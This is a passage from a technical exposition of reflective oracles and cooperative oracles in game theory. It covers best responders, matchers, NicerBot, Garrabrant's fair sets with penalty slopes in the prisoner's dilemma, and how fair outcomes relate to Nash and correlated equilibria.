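2. The revised value of a program comes from its first step of computation. If the program halts at once, the value is whatever it returns. If it flips a coin, the value is the weighted average of the current values of the two programs it could turn into. If it consults the oracle, the value is again an average, weighted by the current probabilities of the two answers.

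The set of allowed revisions is never empty, and it is convex because at a tie the whole interval from 0 to 1 is allowed. The graph is also closed. If a sequence of values for M approaches a limit above p, the values are eventually all above p, so the revised probabilities are eventually all 1, which is the only value allowed at the limit. The rule is therefore a Kakutani map, so it has a fixed point. Random answers at ties have the same role here as the indifferent drivers in the radio forecast example.

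At a fixed point, the two lists agree. We can then follow a program step by step to show that its value equals the actual probability that it returns 1, provided it halts. The proof also covers programs that might run forever. If a program returns 1 with probability 0.3, returns 0 with probability 0.5 and otherwise never halts, the oracle treats it as returning 1 with some fixed probability between 0.3 and 0.5.

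The proof doesn't show how to find the oracle, but Fallenstein and colleagues give a method for any finite set of queries about programs that consult the oracle only on queries in the set, and only a limited number of times. They turn the queries into a game whose Nash equilibria contain the oracle's answers, so any algorithm for finding equilibria will also find the answers. With n queries and at most B calls by each program, the game has n(2B + 1) players. The game for the liar has three players. One player's strategy is the oracle's answer, a second supplies an independent copy of it, and a third plays a variant of matching pennies with the second to keep the copy accurate.

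### Best responders and Nash equilibria

A best responder predicts the others and picks the action with the highest utility given that prediction. With a reflective oracle, it can do this in a single query. Suppose an agent has two actions, 0 and 1, and its utilities lie between 0 and 1. (Any finite set of utilities can be rescaled to fit.) Let u₁ be the expected utility of action 1 with everything else in the world held fixed, and let u₀ be the same for action 0. Write a program E that returns 1 with probability

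(u₁ − u₀ + 1)/2.

The agent takes the action A = O(E, 1/2). If action 1 is better, E returns 1 with probability greater than 1/2, so the oracle answers 1. If action 0 is better, the oracle answers 0. If the two are equally good, the oracle may randomise, and either action is a best reply. An agent with more actions compares the first two, then the better of those with the third, and so on.

E runs the world with each action plugged in, and this world may contain other agents of the same kind. This would normally cause an infinite regress, but each of these agents makes one oracle call and halts, so E can run them safely. Player 1's program queries the oracle about a program that runs player 2, and player 2's program queries it about a program that runs player 1, but no simulation contains another that contains the first.

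In matching pennies, let x be the probability that player 1 chooses heads and y the probability that player 2 does, with heads as action 1. Player 1 gets y on average from heads and 1 − y from tails, so its program E returns 1 with probability y. Player 2 gets 1 − x from heads and x from tails, so its E returns 1 with probability 1 − x. If y were above 1/2, the oracle would have to make x equal to 1. Player 2's E would then never return 1, so y would be 0, a contradiction. If y were below 1/2, x would be 0 and y would be 1, also a contradiction. So y is 1/2, and similar reasoning gives x = 1/2. The players mix as in the game's Nash equilibrium, and their randomness comes from the oracle's answers at exact ties.

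This holds in general. Theorem 4.1 of *Reflective Oracles* considers any number of such agents, each with its own program E, and the probabilities with which they take action 1. These probabilities form a Nash equilibrium exactly when the oracle meets its two conditions on the agents' queries. The proof is short. Meeting the conditions on one agent's query means that this agent takes only actions that are best replies to the others. Meeting them on all the queries means that every agent does so, which is the definition of a Nash equilibrium. (The equilibrium is an ordinary one because the oracle's answers are independent; correlated answers would lead to correlated equilibria.)

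Conversely, for every Nash equilibrium of such a game, some reflective oracle makes the agents play it. The construction fixes the answers to the agents' queries at the equilibrium probabilities. These answers meet the two conditions because the probabilities come from an equilibrium. The existence proof works even with some answers fixed in advance, so it can supply consistent answers to all the other queries.

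When a game has several equilibria, the choice of oracle therefore determines which one the agents play. In the stag hunt, two hunters each choose between a stag and a hare. A hare is worth 3, and a hunter can catch one alone. A stag is worth 4 to each hunter, but they catch it only if both go after it. A best responder hunts the stag if the other does so with probability greater than 3/4, and the hare if the probability is lower. So the game has three equilibria: both hunt the stag, both hunt hares, or both choose the stag with probability 3/4. Each comes from some reflective oracle. The hunters get 4 each in the first and an average of only 3 in the other two, but a reflective oracle need not produce the first.

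In the prisoner's dilemma there is no such choice. When the utilities of the p-and-q game are rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, cooperating always lowers a player's own utility by 1/3. If cooperation is action 1, E returns 1 with probability 1/3, so the oracle answers 0 and both players defect. To cooperate, the players need programs that use their predictions differently.

### Two matchers

A matcher cooperates with the same probability q as its opponent. With a reflective oracle, it can do this by drawing a random number r between 0 and 1, one binary digit at a time, while querying the oracle to narrow down q. It stops once it has determined which is larger, and cooperates if r is below q, which happens with probability q.

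Like FairBot, a matcher is hard to exploit. It always has p = q, so its utility is 2q − q = q, which is never below the 0 it gets from mutual defection. It defects against a program that always defects and against a best responder, which defects whatever the matcher does.

When two matchers meet, both require p = q, so any shared value from 0 to 1 works. Both players get p, so the possible outcomes run in a straight line from mutual defection, where each gets 0, to full cooperation, where each gets 1. There is a reflective oracle for every point on this line. The matchers make its predictions correct by acting on them, whether it predicts that both always cooperate or that both always defect.

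So the two programs can be identical and predict each other perfectly, and still get nothing. Their source code leaves the outcome open, so whether they cooperate depends only on the oracle. Löb's theorem guarantees that two FairBots cooperate, but the definition of a reflective oracle requires only that its answers be correct, which doesn't guarantee cooperation.

### NicerBot

One way to remove the ambiguity is to change the programs slightly. NicerBot cooperates outright with a small probability ε and otherwise matches its opponent, so that

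p = ε + (1 − ε)q.

NicerBot defects with probability 1 − p = (1 − ε)(1 − q), which is slightly less than its opponent's probability of defecting, 1 − q, unless that is 0. If two NicerBots meet, each would have to defect less often than the other, which is impossible unless neither ever defects. So they always cooperate, whichever reflective oracle they use. The same argument works if they have different values of ε, or if one of them is an ordinary matcher.

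Full cooperation is the only fixed point for any ε above 0, even one in a million. If ε is exactly 0, all the fixed points between defection and cooperation come back.

NicerBot can work without an oracle. With probability ε it cooperates at once, and otherwise it runs its opponent's code and copies the result. Two such programs simulate each other in a chain, but each program in the chain has probability ε of ending it, so the chain stops after about 1/ε programs on average. The last program cooperates, and all the others copy it.

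NicerBot's drawback is that it loses a little utility against a program that always defects. Here q = 0, so NicerBot cooperates with probability ε. On average it loses ε and the defector gains 2ε, so with ε = 0.01 the utilities are −0.01 and 0.02. Even this tiny loss violates Yudkowsky's definition of unexploitability, since NicerBot does worse than at the Nash equilibrium while its opponent does better. Garrabrant says that removing this loss was the original aim of the work on cooperative oracles. If the oracle always made ordinary matchers cooperate with each other, they wouldn't need ε, and they would still give nothing to a defector. This requires a rule for choosing among the reflective oracles, and Garrabrant's is based on Pareto optimality.

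Choosing the oracle well can't help if the programs have no good fixed point. Suppose player 1 is a matcher, while player 2 thinks it fair to cooperate only 70% as often as its opponent. Then p = q and q = 0.7p, so the only solution is p = q = 0, which is mutual defection. Replacing the matcher with a NicerBot hardly changes this. With ε = 0.01, player 1 cooperates about 3.3% of the time and player 2 about 2.3%. Each program is willing to cooperate fully on its own terms, but their rules are so rigid that a modest disagreement about fairness destroys nearly all the gains. They need rules that allow compromises such as Yudkowsky's.

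### Later work on reflective oracles

Researchers have since used reflective oracles mainly to study how agents learn about each other. In 1993, the economists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer studied players who repeat a game and update their beliefs about each other's strategies as they play. They showed that such players eventually come close to playing an approximate Nash equilibrium if each player's initial beliefs give some probability to what the others will actually do. This condition, called a "grain of truth", is hard to satisfy because a player's best reply to its beliefs may not be among the strategies the others consider possible. Adding it to those strategies changes the others' beliefs and therefore their own best replies, which may then be missing from the strategies the first player considers possible.

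In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025) solve this problem by considering all the strategies that programs can carry out with access to a given reflective oracle. This class contains every computable strategy and the best replies to beliefs about the class. They prove that players with suitable beliefs over the class converge to approximate equilibria in known repeated games. If the players don't know the game, they can still converge by repeatedly drawing a hypothesis at random from their beliefs and acting on it for a while. One such oracle is limit-computable, so an ordinary computer can produce approximations that converge to its answers, although there may be no way to tell how close an approximation is.

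They write that a reflective oracle "selects a commonly-known fixed point" for the players' beliefs about each other, but they don't rank the possible fixed points by how good each is for the players. They say the assumption that all players share one oracle is critical but hard to justify, except perhaps for members of a common culture or parts of a single mind.

A matcher is safe from exploitation only if both players consult the same oracle. Suppose player 1 consults an oracle under which two matchers always cooperate, while player 2 consults one under which they always defect. Each oracle is reflective for programs that use it, but player 1 will cooperate and player 2 will defect, so player 1 gets −1 and player 2 gets 2. All the players would therefore have to follow the same rule for choosing a good oracle.

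*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) describes agents that predict their own actions along with the rest of the world, so an agent can treat its own choice as evidence about what similar agents will do. Two identical agents can cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma because each expects the other to choose as it does. In one example, the agents end up cooperating if the probability they initially give to the other being an exact copy is above a certain threshold, and defecting if it is below. Whether these agents cooperate therefore depends on their beliefs about similarity, whereas for two matchers it depends on the choice of fixed point.

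Meulemans and colleagues also propose an alternative to the reflective oracle, the "reflective universal inductor". It answers questions about one particular predictor, which averages over all programs of a certain kind and gives more weight to simpler ones. Programs that never halt can distort predictions made with a reflective oracle, but they don't distort this predictor's. The drawbacks are that all agents must start from the same prior beliefs and can plan only a limited number of steps ahead. They prove that such a predictor exists, again by finding a consistent solution to a self-referential definition, but leave open whether there is only one. If there are several, the proof gives no basis for choosing among them.

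*Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (Kusum, 2026) uses a reflective oracle to build a predictor that can learn a regularity in part of a sequence, such as every even digit repeating the one before it, even if the rest follows no computable rule. Kusum fixes one reflective oracle at the start and proves the results relative to it. That is enough for a single predictor, since the results hold whichever oracle it uses, but for two matchers the choice of oracle determines whether they get 1 each or 0.

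## Fair sets: a formal definition of not being exploited

When a matcher meets a player that thinks it fair to cooperate only 70% as often as its opponent, both defect, because each player's rule allows only one reply to anything the other might do. Garrabrant instead lets each player accept a set of outcomes, then looks for a good outcome that everyone accepts. He developed this approach with Sam Eisenstat, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nisan Stiennon, and published it in June 2017 as part of *Cooperative Oracles*.

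### The bargaining procedure

In a game with n players, each player i chooses a strategy rᵢ, a probability distribution over its actions. An outcome r is a list of strategies, one per player. Each player has a utility function Uᵢ, which varies continuously with the outcome, and a fair set Fᵢ, which contains all the outcomes in which the player does not consider itself exploited.

The procedure in *Cooperative Oracles* has two steps:

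1. Find F, the set of outcomes that belong to every player's fair set.
2. Choose an outcome that is Pareto optimal in F. If there are several, choose one arbitrarily.

The second step compares outcomes only with others in F, so the result can fall short of the Pareto frontier of the whole game. This lets the procedure accommodate Yudkowsky's principle that a player may accept an unfair bargain if the other side also loses by it.

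Garrabrant warns that "fair" is a slightly odd word here, because a player's fair set excludes only outcomes in which that player feels exploited. The player may still consider it fair to exploit others. In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, a player's fair set could include the outcome in which it defects and its opponent cooperates.

A fair set is a set of outcomes, not of utilities, so it doesn't depend on how each player's utilities are scaled. A player might describe its fair set as "the other player gets no more utility than I do". If we double the other player's utilities, the description becomes "the other player gets no more than twice what I do", but the set contains the same outcomes.

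Dividing the gains from cooperation is usually a problem for the group as a whole. Garrabrant finds the procedure interesting mainly because it turns this into a separate problem for each player. Each player specifies what it considers fair to itself, and a suitable oracle then determines the division. He adds that how a player should define what is fair to itself is "still wide open".

### Which sets can be fair sets

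If players could choose any fair sets they liked, there might be no outcome acceptable to all of them. Garrabrant therefore requires each player's fair set to come from a Kakutani map fᵢ, which assigns to every outcome r a nonempty, convex set of strategies for that player and has a closed graph. The fair set consists of exactly the outcomes r for which the player's strategy rᵢ belongs to fᵢ(r).

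We can think of fᵢ as the player's reaction to a proposed outcome. If the strategies that fᵢ assigns include the player's own part in the proposal, the player is content to go along. Otherwise the player would do something else, so the proposal fails.

Whatever the other players do, the player therefore has some response that avoids exploitation. If the other players' strategies are fixed, fᵢ becomes a Kakutani map from the player's own strategies to sets of its own strategies. By Kakutani's theorem, this map has a fixed point, which is a response in the fair set.

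This rules out a player insisting on a minimum utility that it can't secure by itself. For example, in the prisoner's dilemma with U1 = 2q − p and U2 = 2p − q, player 1 can't choose "I get at least 1" as its fair set. If player 2 defects, U1 is −p, which is at most 0, so player 1 would have no acceptable response.

The condition also requires some continuity. Suppose player 1 wants to cooperate fully if q is above 1/2, wants to defect fully if q is below 1/2, and accepts either choice at exactly 1/2. Player 1 then has an acceptable response to every q. But if player 2 always wants to do the opposite of player 1, so that its fair set is q = 1 − p, no outcome is acceptable to both. If p is 1, q has to be 0, and player 1 would rather defect, while if p is 0, q has to be 1, and player 1 would rather cooperate.

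Player 1's set is therefore not a valid fair set. For it to be valid, player 1 must also accept every value of p when q is exactly 1/2, which connects the set's two pieces. The players then have one outcome in common, p = q = 1/2. The indifferent drivers filled the same kind of gap in the radio forecast example.

A theorem that Felix Browder proved in 1960 makes this idea of continuity more precise. Suppose a continuous function f(x, y) takes values in the same region as y, and consider all the pairs for which f(x, y) = y. Browder's theorem says that some connected piece of this set includes a pair for every possible x. Browder proved it for an x that ranges from 0 to 1. Solan and Solan (2022), in *Browder's Theorem*, give an elementary proof for much more general ranges of x. If x stands for the other players' strategies and y for player i's own, the theorem says that the fair set contains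 a single connected piece with a response to everything the others might do. (It applies when fᵢ assigns exactly one strategy to each outcome, as it does in all of Garrabrant's examples.)

The player cannot always choose its response as a continuous function of what the others do. Solan and Solan (2021), in *Browder's Theorem through Brouwer's Fixed Point Theorem*, give a counterexample that we can turn into a fair set. Suppose player 2 cooperates with probability t, and player 1 accepts only p = (1 + sin(1/t))/2 if t is above 0, but any p if t is 0. This fair set is valid, but as t shrinks to 0, the only acceptable p swings between 0 and 1 infinitely often and so has no limit.

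In practice, valid fair sets are easy to construct. If the player has a fallback strategy c, such as always defecting, then any closed set of outcomes that contains every outcome in which the player uses c is a valid fair set. The argument resembles a construction in *Distributed Cooperation*, a later post on how players might find a Pareto optimal outcome for themselves. We can define fᵢ to leave the player's strategy unchanged when the outcome is in the set, and otherwise to move it part of the way towards c, by an amount that grows with the distance from the set. This map is continuous and leaves the strategy unchanged only at outcomes in the set. All the players in Garrabrant's examples have a fallback of this kind.

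Garrabrant grants that the condition may look arbitrary, but says we should expect it from agents that learn about each other through something like a reflective oracle. Such an agent can estimate a probability as precisely as it likes, but it can't reliably tell whether the probability is exactly 1/2. It therefore can't jump from defection to cooperation at 1/2 without possibly randomising there. *Cooperative Oracles*, a sequel to the same post, describes this as giving players only "continuous(ish) access to the game state".

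### Why an acceptable outcome always exists

The existence proof has two parts. The first is to show that F, the set of outcomes acceptable to everyone, is nonempty and compact.

We can combine the players' maps into a single map f, which takes an outcome r to all the outcomes formed by picking a strategy for player 1 from f1(r), a strategy for player 2 from f2(r), and so on. Each player's map has nonempty, convex values and a closed graph, so f does too. The set of all outcomes is compact and convex, so by Kakutani's theorem f has a fixed point. An outcome is a fixed point of f exactly when each player's strategy belongs to the set that the player's own map assigns to that outcome, which means the outcome is in every fair set. So F is the set of fixed points of f, and it is nonempty. It is also compact, because the graph of f is closed and so a limit of fixed points is a fixed point.

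The second part is to find a Pareto optimum in F:

1. A continuous function on a nonempty compact set has a maximum. Let S1 be the set of outcomes in F at which U1 is greatest. This set is also nonempty and compact.
2. Let S2 be the set of outcomes in S1 at which U2 is greatest, and continue in this way until Sₙ.
3. Take any outcome r in Sₙ, and suppose that some other outcome r′ in F is at least as good for everyone and better for someone. Let player j be the first player for whom it is better. For all earlier players, r′ is exactly as good as r, so r′ is still in the running when we maximise Uⱼ.
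4. But then r doesn't maximise Uⱼ, which contradicts the way we chose it. So no such r′ exists, and r is Pareto optimal in F.

The proof gives player 1 priority over player 2, but we could instead maximise any weighted sum of the utilities with positive weights. An outcome that is better for someone and worse for nobody has a greater sum.

The theorem holds however much the players disagree, but the outcome may still be bad. If their ideas of fairness are very different, mutual defection may be the only outcome they can both accept.

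### Two players who refuse to get less than the other

In Garrabrant's first example, each player in the prisoner's dilemma considers itself exploited if the other gets more utility than it does. Player 1 therefore requires 2q − p ≥ 2p − q, which simplifies to p ≤ q, and Player 2 requires q ≤ p. Neither is willing to cooperate more often than its opponent.

The function f1(p, q) = min(p, q) shows that player 1's set is valid. It is continuous, and it leaves p unchanged exactly when p ≤ q. When p > q, it lowers p to q. The same function works for player 2, with the roles swapped.

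The two fair sets overlap where p = q. Both players then get p, so the only Pareto optimum is full cooperation, where each gets 1. Two matchers have the same possible outcomes, but the oracle determined which one they got, whereas here the second step of the procedure determines it.

These players also lose nothing to an opponent that always defects. If q is 0, player 1 requires p ≤ 0, so it defects too. NicerBot loses a small amount in this case. *Prediction Based Robust Cooperation* also says that NicerBot doesn't look like something a general decision theory would produce.

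The same post also describes a different way to achieve cooperation. Each player receives a random prediction, which is "cooperate" or "defect" with the same probability that the opponent takes that action. A program called ProbabilisticFairBot copies this prediction, and cooperates if the prediction is empty. To work out how two such programs behave, we give one of them an empty prediction, pass its action to the other as a prediction, and keep alternating. The first cooperates, and from then on they copy each other's cooperation. If they defected on empty predictions instead, they would copy defection forever. The fixed point therefore depends on how the programs respond to an empty prediction, which never occurs in the actual game. One commenter worried about opponents that behave well while the chain of predictions is finite but defect when it is infinite. Fair sets avoid this problem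 because the choice of fixed point depends only on how good the outcomes are for the players.

### Two players who each claim more than the other will grant

In Garrabrant's second example, the players have a real disagreement. Each thinks it should cooperate 90% of the time while the other always cooperates. At p = 0.9 and q = 1, player 1 gets 2 − 0.9 = 1.1 and player 2 gets 1.8 − 1 = 0.8. So each player thinks it should get 1.1 and the other should get 0.8.

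Neither will let the other have more than 0.8. Each also wants the other to do best by agreeing to its own fair point, so it uses a penalty slope of 0.1: for each unit by which it falls short of 1.1, the other must fall short of 0.8 by at least 0.1. For player 1 the condition is

0.8 − U2 ≥ 0.1(1.1 − U1).

Substituting U1 = 2q − p and U2 = 2p − q gives

0.8 − 2p + q ≥ 0.11 − 0.2q + 0.1p.

Collecting the terms gives 2.1p ≤ 0.69 + 1.2q, and multiplying by 100/3 and dividing by 70 gives

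p ≤ (23 + 40q)/70.

Player 1's fair set is valid because (23 + 40q)/70 is always between 23/70 and 0.9, so min(p, (23 + 40q)/70) is a possible strategy for every p and q. By symmetry, player 2 requires q ≤ (23 + 40p)/70.

The two conditions enclose a kite with corners at (0, 0), (23/70, 0), (0, 23/70) and (23/30, 23/30). Each player's utility is linear in p and q, so it is greatest at a corner. Both players get 23/30 (about 0.77) at the last corner, and neither gets more than about 0.66 at any of the others. Both therefore prefer p = q = 23/30 to every other point in the kite, which makes it the only Pareto optimum.

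Each player gets less than the 0.8 its opponent was willing to grant. But even though their claims conflict sharply, the two players achieve more than three quarters of what full cooperation would give them.

### How steep the penalty can be

With a penalty slope of s instead of 0.1, player 1's condition becomes

p ≤ (0.8 − 1.1s + (1 + 2s)q)/(2 + s).

When q is 1, the right-hand side is 0.9 whatever the slope is, because player 1 always accepts its own fair point. If both players use the same slope, they end up with p = q, and each gets a utility x that satisfies 0.8 − x = s(1.1 − x). So

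x = (0.8 − 1.1s)/(1 − s).

| Penalty slope s | Utility of each player |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 |
| 0.1 | 0.77 |
| 0.25 | 0.70 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | 0.10 |
| 8/11 (about 0.73) | 0 |

The same formula can be written as x = 1.1 − 0.3/(1 − s), where 0.3 is the gap between what each player claims and what the other would give it. A small penalty lowers x only a little, but x falls faster and faster as the slope s rises. The penalties compound because when player 1 lowers what player 2 gets, player 2 falls further short of its own fair point and lowers what player 1 gets in return.

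If s is above 8/11, player 1's fair set is no longer valid. Suppose player 2 always defects. Player 1's best protection is to defect too, which gives both players 0. But player 1 is then 1.1 short of its fair point, so it wants player 2 to be at least 1.1s short of 0.8, which means getting at most 0.8 − 1.1s. That is negative if s is above 8/11. Player 1 can't bring this about, so it considers itself exploited whatever it does. If both players use such a slope, no outcome is acceptable to both. Garrabrant mentions that other numbers might have made the fair sets invalid, and this is how that can happen.

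A player can still use a steeper slope if it makes an exception and always accepts outcomes in which it defects. This corresponds to the last resort in Yudkowsky's descending list.

At exactly 8/11, player 1's condition simplifies to p ≤ 0.9q, so it cooperates at most 90% as often as its opponent. Two players with this rule can agree only on mutual defection. The condition p ≤ q from the first example is also the steepest of its kind, with a penalty slope of 1 from the fair point (1, 1).

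This explains what went wrong between the matcher and the player that cooperated only 70% as often as its opponent. The second player considers it fair to get 1.3 while the matcher gets 0.4. Its rule amounts to a penalty slope of 4/13, the steepest this fair point allows. If both players keep their fair points but lower their slopes to 0.1, the matcher cooperates about 75% of the time and the second player about 55%, and they get about 0.36 and 0.94 instead of 0 each.

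Gentle slopes can leave a player exploitable, a drawback Garrabrant doesn't mention. Suppose a player from the second example meets an opponent that always defects. The player accepts any p up to 23/70, and all of these values are Pareto optimal in F, since more cooperation helps the opponent and hurts the player. If the arbitrary choice falls on p = 23/70, the player gets −0.33 and the defector gets 0.66. The player's loss violates Yudkowsky's definition of unexploitability, as does NicerBot's much smaller loss.

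The player can avoid this by also requiring a payoff of at least 0, which means p ≤ 2q, so it defects against a defector. Its fair set is still valid, because defecting always satisfies both conditions. The new condition matters only when q is below 0.23, so two such players still end up at p = q = 23/30.

### No penalty: Armstrong's outcome

At a slope of 0, player 1 requires only that player 2 get at most 0.8, and player 2 requires the same of player 1. Both can get 0.8 by cooperating 80% of the time, so this is the only Pareto optimum in F. It is also Armstrong's outcome, in which each player gets what the other considers fair for it. One reader of *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation* had already described Armstrong's proposal as the special case of Yudkowsky's in which the penalty is always zero.

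Pirates, who break ties at the other side's expense, cause the same problem here. If player 2 uses a slope of 0, player 1 can refuse to let it have more than 0, which means p ≤ q/2, and still get 0.8. If player 2 uses a slope of 0.1, the same refusal leaves player 1 with 0.69, less than the 0.77 its fair set from the second example would have given it.

### An unconditional cooperator

In the third example, player 1 has the same fair set as in the first, p ≤ q. Player 2 always cooperates, so f2(p, q) = 1. It considers an outcome fair whenever it cooperates, whatever player 1 does, so its fair set is q = 1.

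Player 1's condition is then always satisfied, since p can't be greater than 1. F contains every outcome in which player 2 cooperates. In these outcomes, player 1 gets a utility of 2 − p and player 2 gets 2p − 1. Raising p helps player 2 and hurts player 1, so every outcome in F is Pareto optimal. The result can be anywhere from (1, 1) to (2, −1). Garrabrant says only that the result depends on how we choose among the Pareto optima, which the procedure leaves open.

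The gap also arises with players who aren't unconditional cooperators. Suppose two modest players each think they should get 0.8 and the other should get 1.1. Both then accept every point on the frontier between (0.8, 1.1) and (1.1, 0.8), and the procedure doesn't choose among these points. Players' fair sets meet at a point when they claim more than there is to share, but when they claim less, the procedure doesn't determine who gets the remainder.

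Player 1 could settle the third example by changing its fair set. If it were a matcher, with the fair set p = q, it would cooperate fully and both players would get 1. It could also exploit player 2 by requiring p ≤ 100(1 − q) in addition to p ≤ q as before. If q is 1, player 1 then has to defect, so it gets 2 and the unconditional cooperator gets −1. Against a matcher, the two conditions allow cooperation up to p = q = 100/101, so both players get about 0.99. This is a valid fair set because player 1 can always defect, so we should take literally Garrabrant's remark that players may find it fair to exploit others.

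However, the trick fails against an opponent that cooperates 99% of the time whatever happens, because player 1 is then allowed to cooperate 99% of the time as well. PrudentBot can tell an unconditional cooperator from a FairBot by reasoning about their code, but a fair set depends only on the players' action probabilities.

### Degrees of fairness and repeated bargaining

One reader of *Cooperative Oracles* asked whether fairness could come in degrees, so that an outcome could be more or less fair instead of either in or out of the fair set. Garrabrant didn't see how. The closest idea he had was to let players choose randomly between several fair sets, but he didn't see what that would achieve.

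A penalty slope already does part of what the reader wanted, since it lets a player accept outcomes that it considers less than ideal if the other side loses utility in return. If players gave each outcome a fairness score, the procedure would also need a way to weigh one player's score against another's, and like utilities, the scores would have no common scale. Set membership avoids this problem because each player either accepts an outcome or doesn't.

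The other suggestion was for cases like the third example. If several Pareto optima remain, the players could treat them as a new set of possibilities, apply their notions of fairness to those, and repeat until nothing changes. Garrabrant replied that the original set of outcomes is a product of the sets of actions available to each player, so players can rule out outcomes through their own actions, but they can't do this once the outcomes are restricted to the Pareto optimal ones.

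In the third example, the remaining outcomes have q = 1 and any value of p. Player 2 might now want to rule out those with p below 1/2, where it gets less than 0, but only player 1 controls p. Player 2 could protect itself only by cooperating less, which the restriction to q = 1 prevents.

The problem also arises when both players still have some influence. Suppose the remaining outcomes are the whole frontier of the prisoner's dilemma, where at least one player always cooperates, and each player accepts only outcomes that give it at least 1.1. No outcome on the frontier satisfies both. In the original game, these demands would not have been valid fair sets, because neither player can secure 1.1 against a defector. A fair set there must contain an acceptable response to everything the other player might do. This condition can't be applied on the frontier, because a player that changes its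 strategy alone will usually leave the frontier. Without the condition, Kakutani's theorem no longer ensures that some outcome is acceptable to both players.

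## How fair outcomes relate to Nash and correlated equilibria

Garrabrant proves that an acceptable outcome exists by combining one Kakutani map per player and taking a fixed point, just as Nash does to prove that an equilibrium exists. Nash's theorem is the special case in which every player accepts an outcome exactly when its own strategy is a best reply.

### Best replies as a fair set

The map behind this fair set assigns to each outcome all of the player's best replies to the others' strategies. Nash's proof shows that this map is a Kakutani map, so the fair set is valid. If every player uses a fair set of this kind, an outcome is acceptable to everyone exactly when each strategy is a best reply to the rest, so F is the set of Nash equilibria.

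This requires each player's utility to be a probability-weighted average over its actions. *Cooperative Oracles* allows any continuous utility function, so a player that dislikes randomising might like p = 0 and p = 1 equally and prefer both to anything in between. Its best replies would then not form a convex set, so "I play a best reply" might not be a valid fair set.

When the fair sets are valid, the Pareto step only has to choose among the equilibria. In the stag hunt, an ordinary reflective oracle might make best responders play any of the three equilibria, but the Pareto step selects the one in which both hunters hunt the stag.

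Later work on reflective oracles has mostly stayed within this special case. For example, Wyeth and colleagues construct a Nash equilibrium that programs with a reflective oracle can compute. Informally, each player assumes that the others are all playing best responses to the same combination of strategies.

### Cooperation that is not an equilibrium

The players in Garrabrant's first example, who each refuse to get less than the other, end up at p = q = 1. This is not a Nash equilibrium of the prisoner's dilemma. If q stays at 1, player 1's utility is 2 − p, so it could get 2 instead of 1 by defecting.

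At a point in F, each player only has to do something its own rule allows, given a correct prediction of what the others do. Nash equilibrium also requires the rule to maximise the player's utility with the others' strategies held fixed. Without this requirement, a player can have a fair set that contains exactly the outcomes in which it uses some fixed strategy, as the unconditional cooperator does. If all players have fair sets of this kind, any combination of strategies can be the outcome, including one that gives player 1 a utility of −1 and player 2 a utility of 2. So we can't predict anything from the procedure until we know the players' fair sets. Whether a player does well to adopt a particular fair set is a question about a different game, in which the players choose their fair sets.

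When a matcher meets a best responder, both defect, even though the best responder predicts the matcher correctly and replies optimally to that prediction. This happens because the best responder treats the matcher's probability of cooperating as fixed, when it depends on the best responder's own probability. If the best responder always cooperated, the matcher would too, and both would get 1.

### Correlated equilibrium

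We can also loosen Nash equilibrium by keeping the best replies but dropping the assumption that players randomise independently, as the game theorist Robert Aumann did in 1974. *‘Subjectivity and correlation in randomized strategies’* (Forges and Ray, 2024) reviews what followed from his paper.

The usual description involves a mediator, who draws a combination of actions from a joint distribution that all the players know and privately tells each player its own action. The distribution is a correlated equilibrium if no player expects to gain by doing something else, assuming that the others do as they are told. Write p(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) for the probability that player i's action is aᵢ and the others' actions are a₋ᵢ. For every player i, every action aᵢ and every alternative bᵢ, we require

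Σ p(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) × [uᵢ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(bᵢ, a₋ᵢ)] ≥ 0,

where the sum runs over all combinations a₋ᵢ of the others' actions. If the mediator draws the actions independently, a player learns nothing about the others from its own instruction, and the condition reduces to Nash's.

*Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality* (Aumann, 1987) illustrates the idea with the game of Chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and each can swerve or go straight. In this version, both get 6 if both swerve and 0 if they crash. If only one swerves, that driver gets 2 and the other gets 7. Suppose the mediator chooses each of the three outcomes without a crash with probability 1/3. A driver told to go straight knows that the other will swerve, and prefers 7 to 6. A driver told to swerve thinks the other is equally likely to swerve or go straight, so swerving gives 4 on average and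 going straight gives 3.5. Both therefore obey, and each gets 5 on average. If they instead randomize independently, they get only 4⅔ each in equilibrium, and no mixture of the game's Nash equilibria gives both of them 5.

The conditions for a correlated equilibrium are linear inequalities in the probabilities, so the correlated equilibria of a game form a convex set. In particular, any mixture of Nash equilibria is a correlated equilibrium. The set of Nash equilibria is often not convex. In the stag hunt, for example, hunting the stag with probability 1 or 0 is part of an equilibrium, but hunting it with probability 1/2 is not.

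A correlated equilibrium can arise without a mediator. Aumann considers players who share prior beliefs about the whole state of the world, including what each of them will do, and then receive different information. He proves that if, in every state, each player maximises its expected utility given its information, the resulting distribution of actions is a correlated equilibrium. The players don't need to know each other's strategies. The usual argument for Nash equilibrium assumes that they do, which Aumann considers restrictive.

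A similar result holds for agents that learn about each other by reasoning. A logical inductor is an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements, including statements about what programs do, and improves them over time. According to *Logical Inductors Converge to Correlated Equilibria (Kinda)*, logical inductors of similar strength that play a game repeatedly converge to correlated equilibria of the one-shot game. The title includes "kinda" partly because the argument has problems if one inductor can simulate the other.

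Correlation can't produce cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, however. In the p-and-q game, a player told to cooperate gains 1 by defecting, whatever the player learns from the instruction about the other player, so mutual defection is the only correlated equilibrium. In a version Aumann gives, mutual cooperation gives each player 2, and a lone defector gets 6 while the cooperator gets 0. If a coin toss decides which player defects, each gets 3 on average, which is better than mutual cooperation. This isn't an equilibrium either, because the player told to cooperate would rather defect.

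Forges and Ray also describe a looser concept, coarse correlated equilibrium, in which players decide whether to commit to the mediator's choice before they hear it. In one of their games, this raises both players' payoffs from 3 to 4. It doesn't help in the p-and-q game, where a player that refuses to commit and defects gains 1 whenever the mediator would have made it cooperate.

### Oracles with correlated answers

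Ordinary reflective oracles lead to Nash equilibria because Fallenstein and colleagues assume that separate calls to the oracle are independent. *MIRIx Stanford report* describes how participants in a 2015 workshop tried to remove this assumption. They used a probability distribution over deterministic oracles, which allowed answers to different queries to be correlated, and left the rest of the definition almost unchanged. This did not produce correlated equilibria, because each player's action had to be a best reply to the overall distribution of the others' actions, ignoring anything the player could infer from its own action. With two players, this means the overall frequencies of their actions must form a Nash equilibrium.

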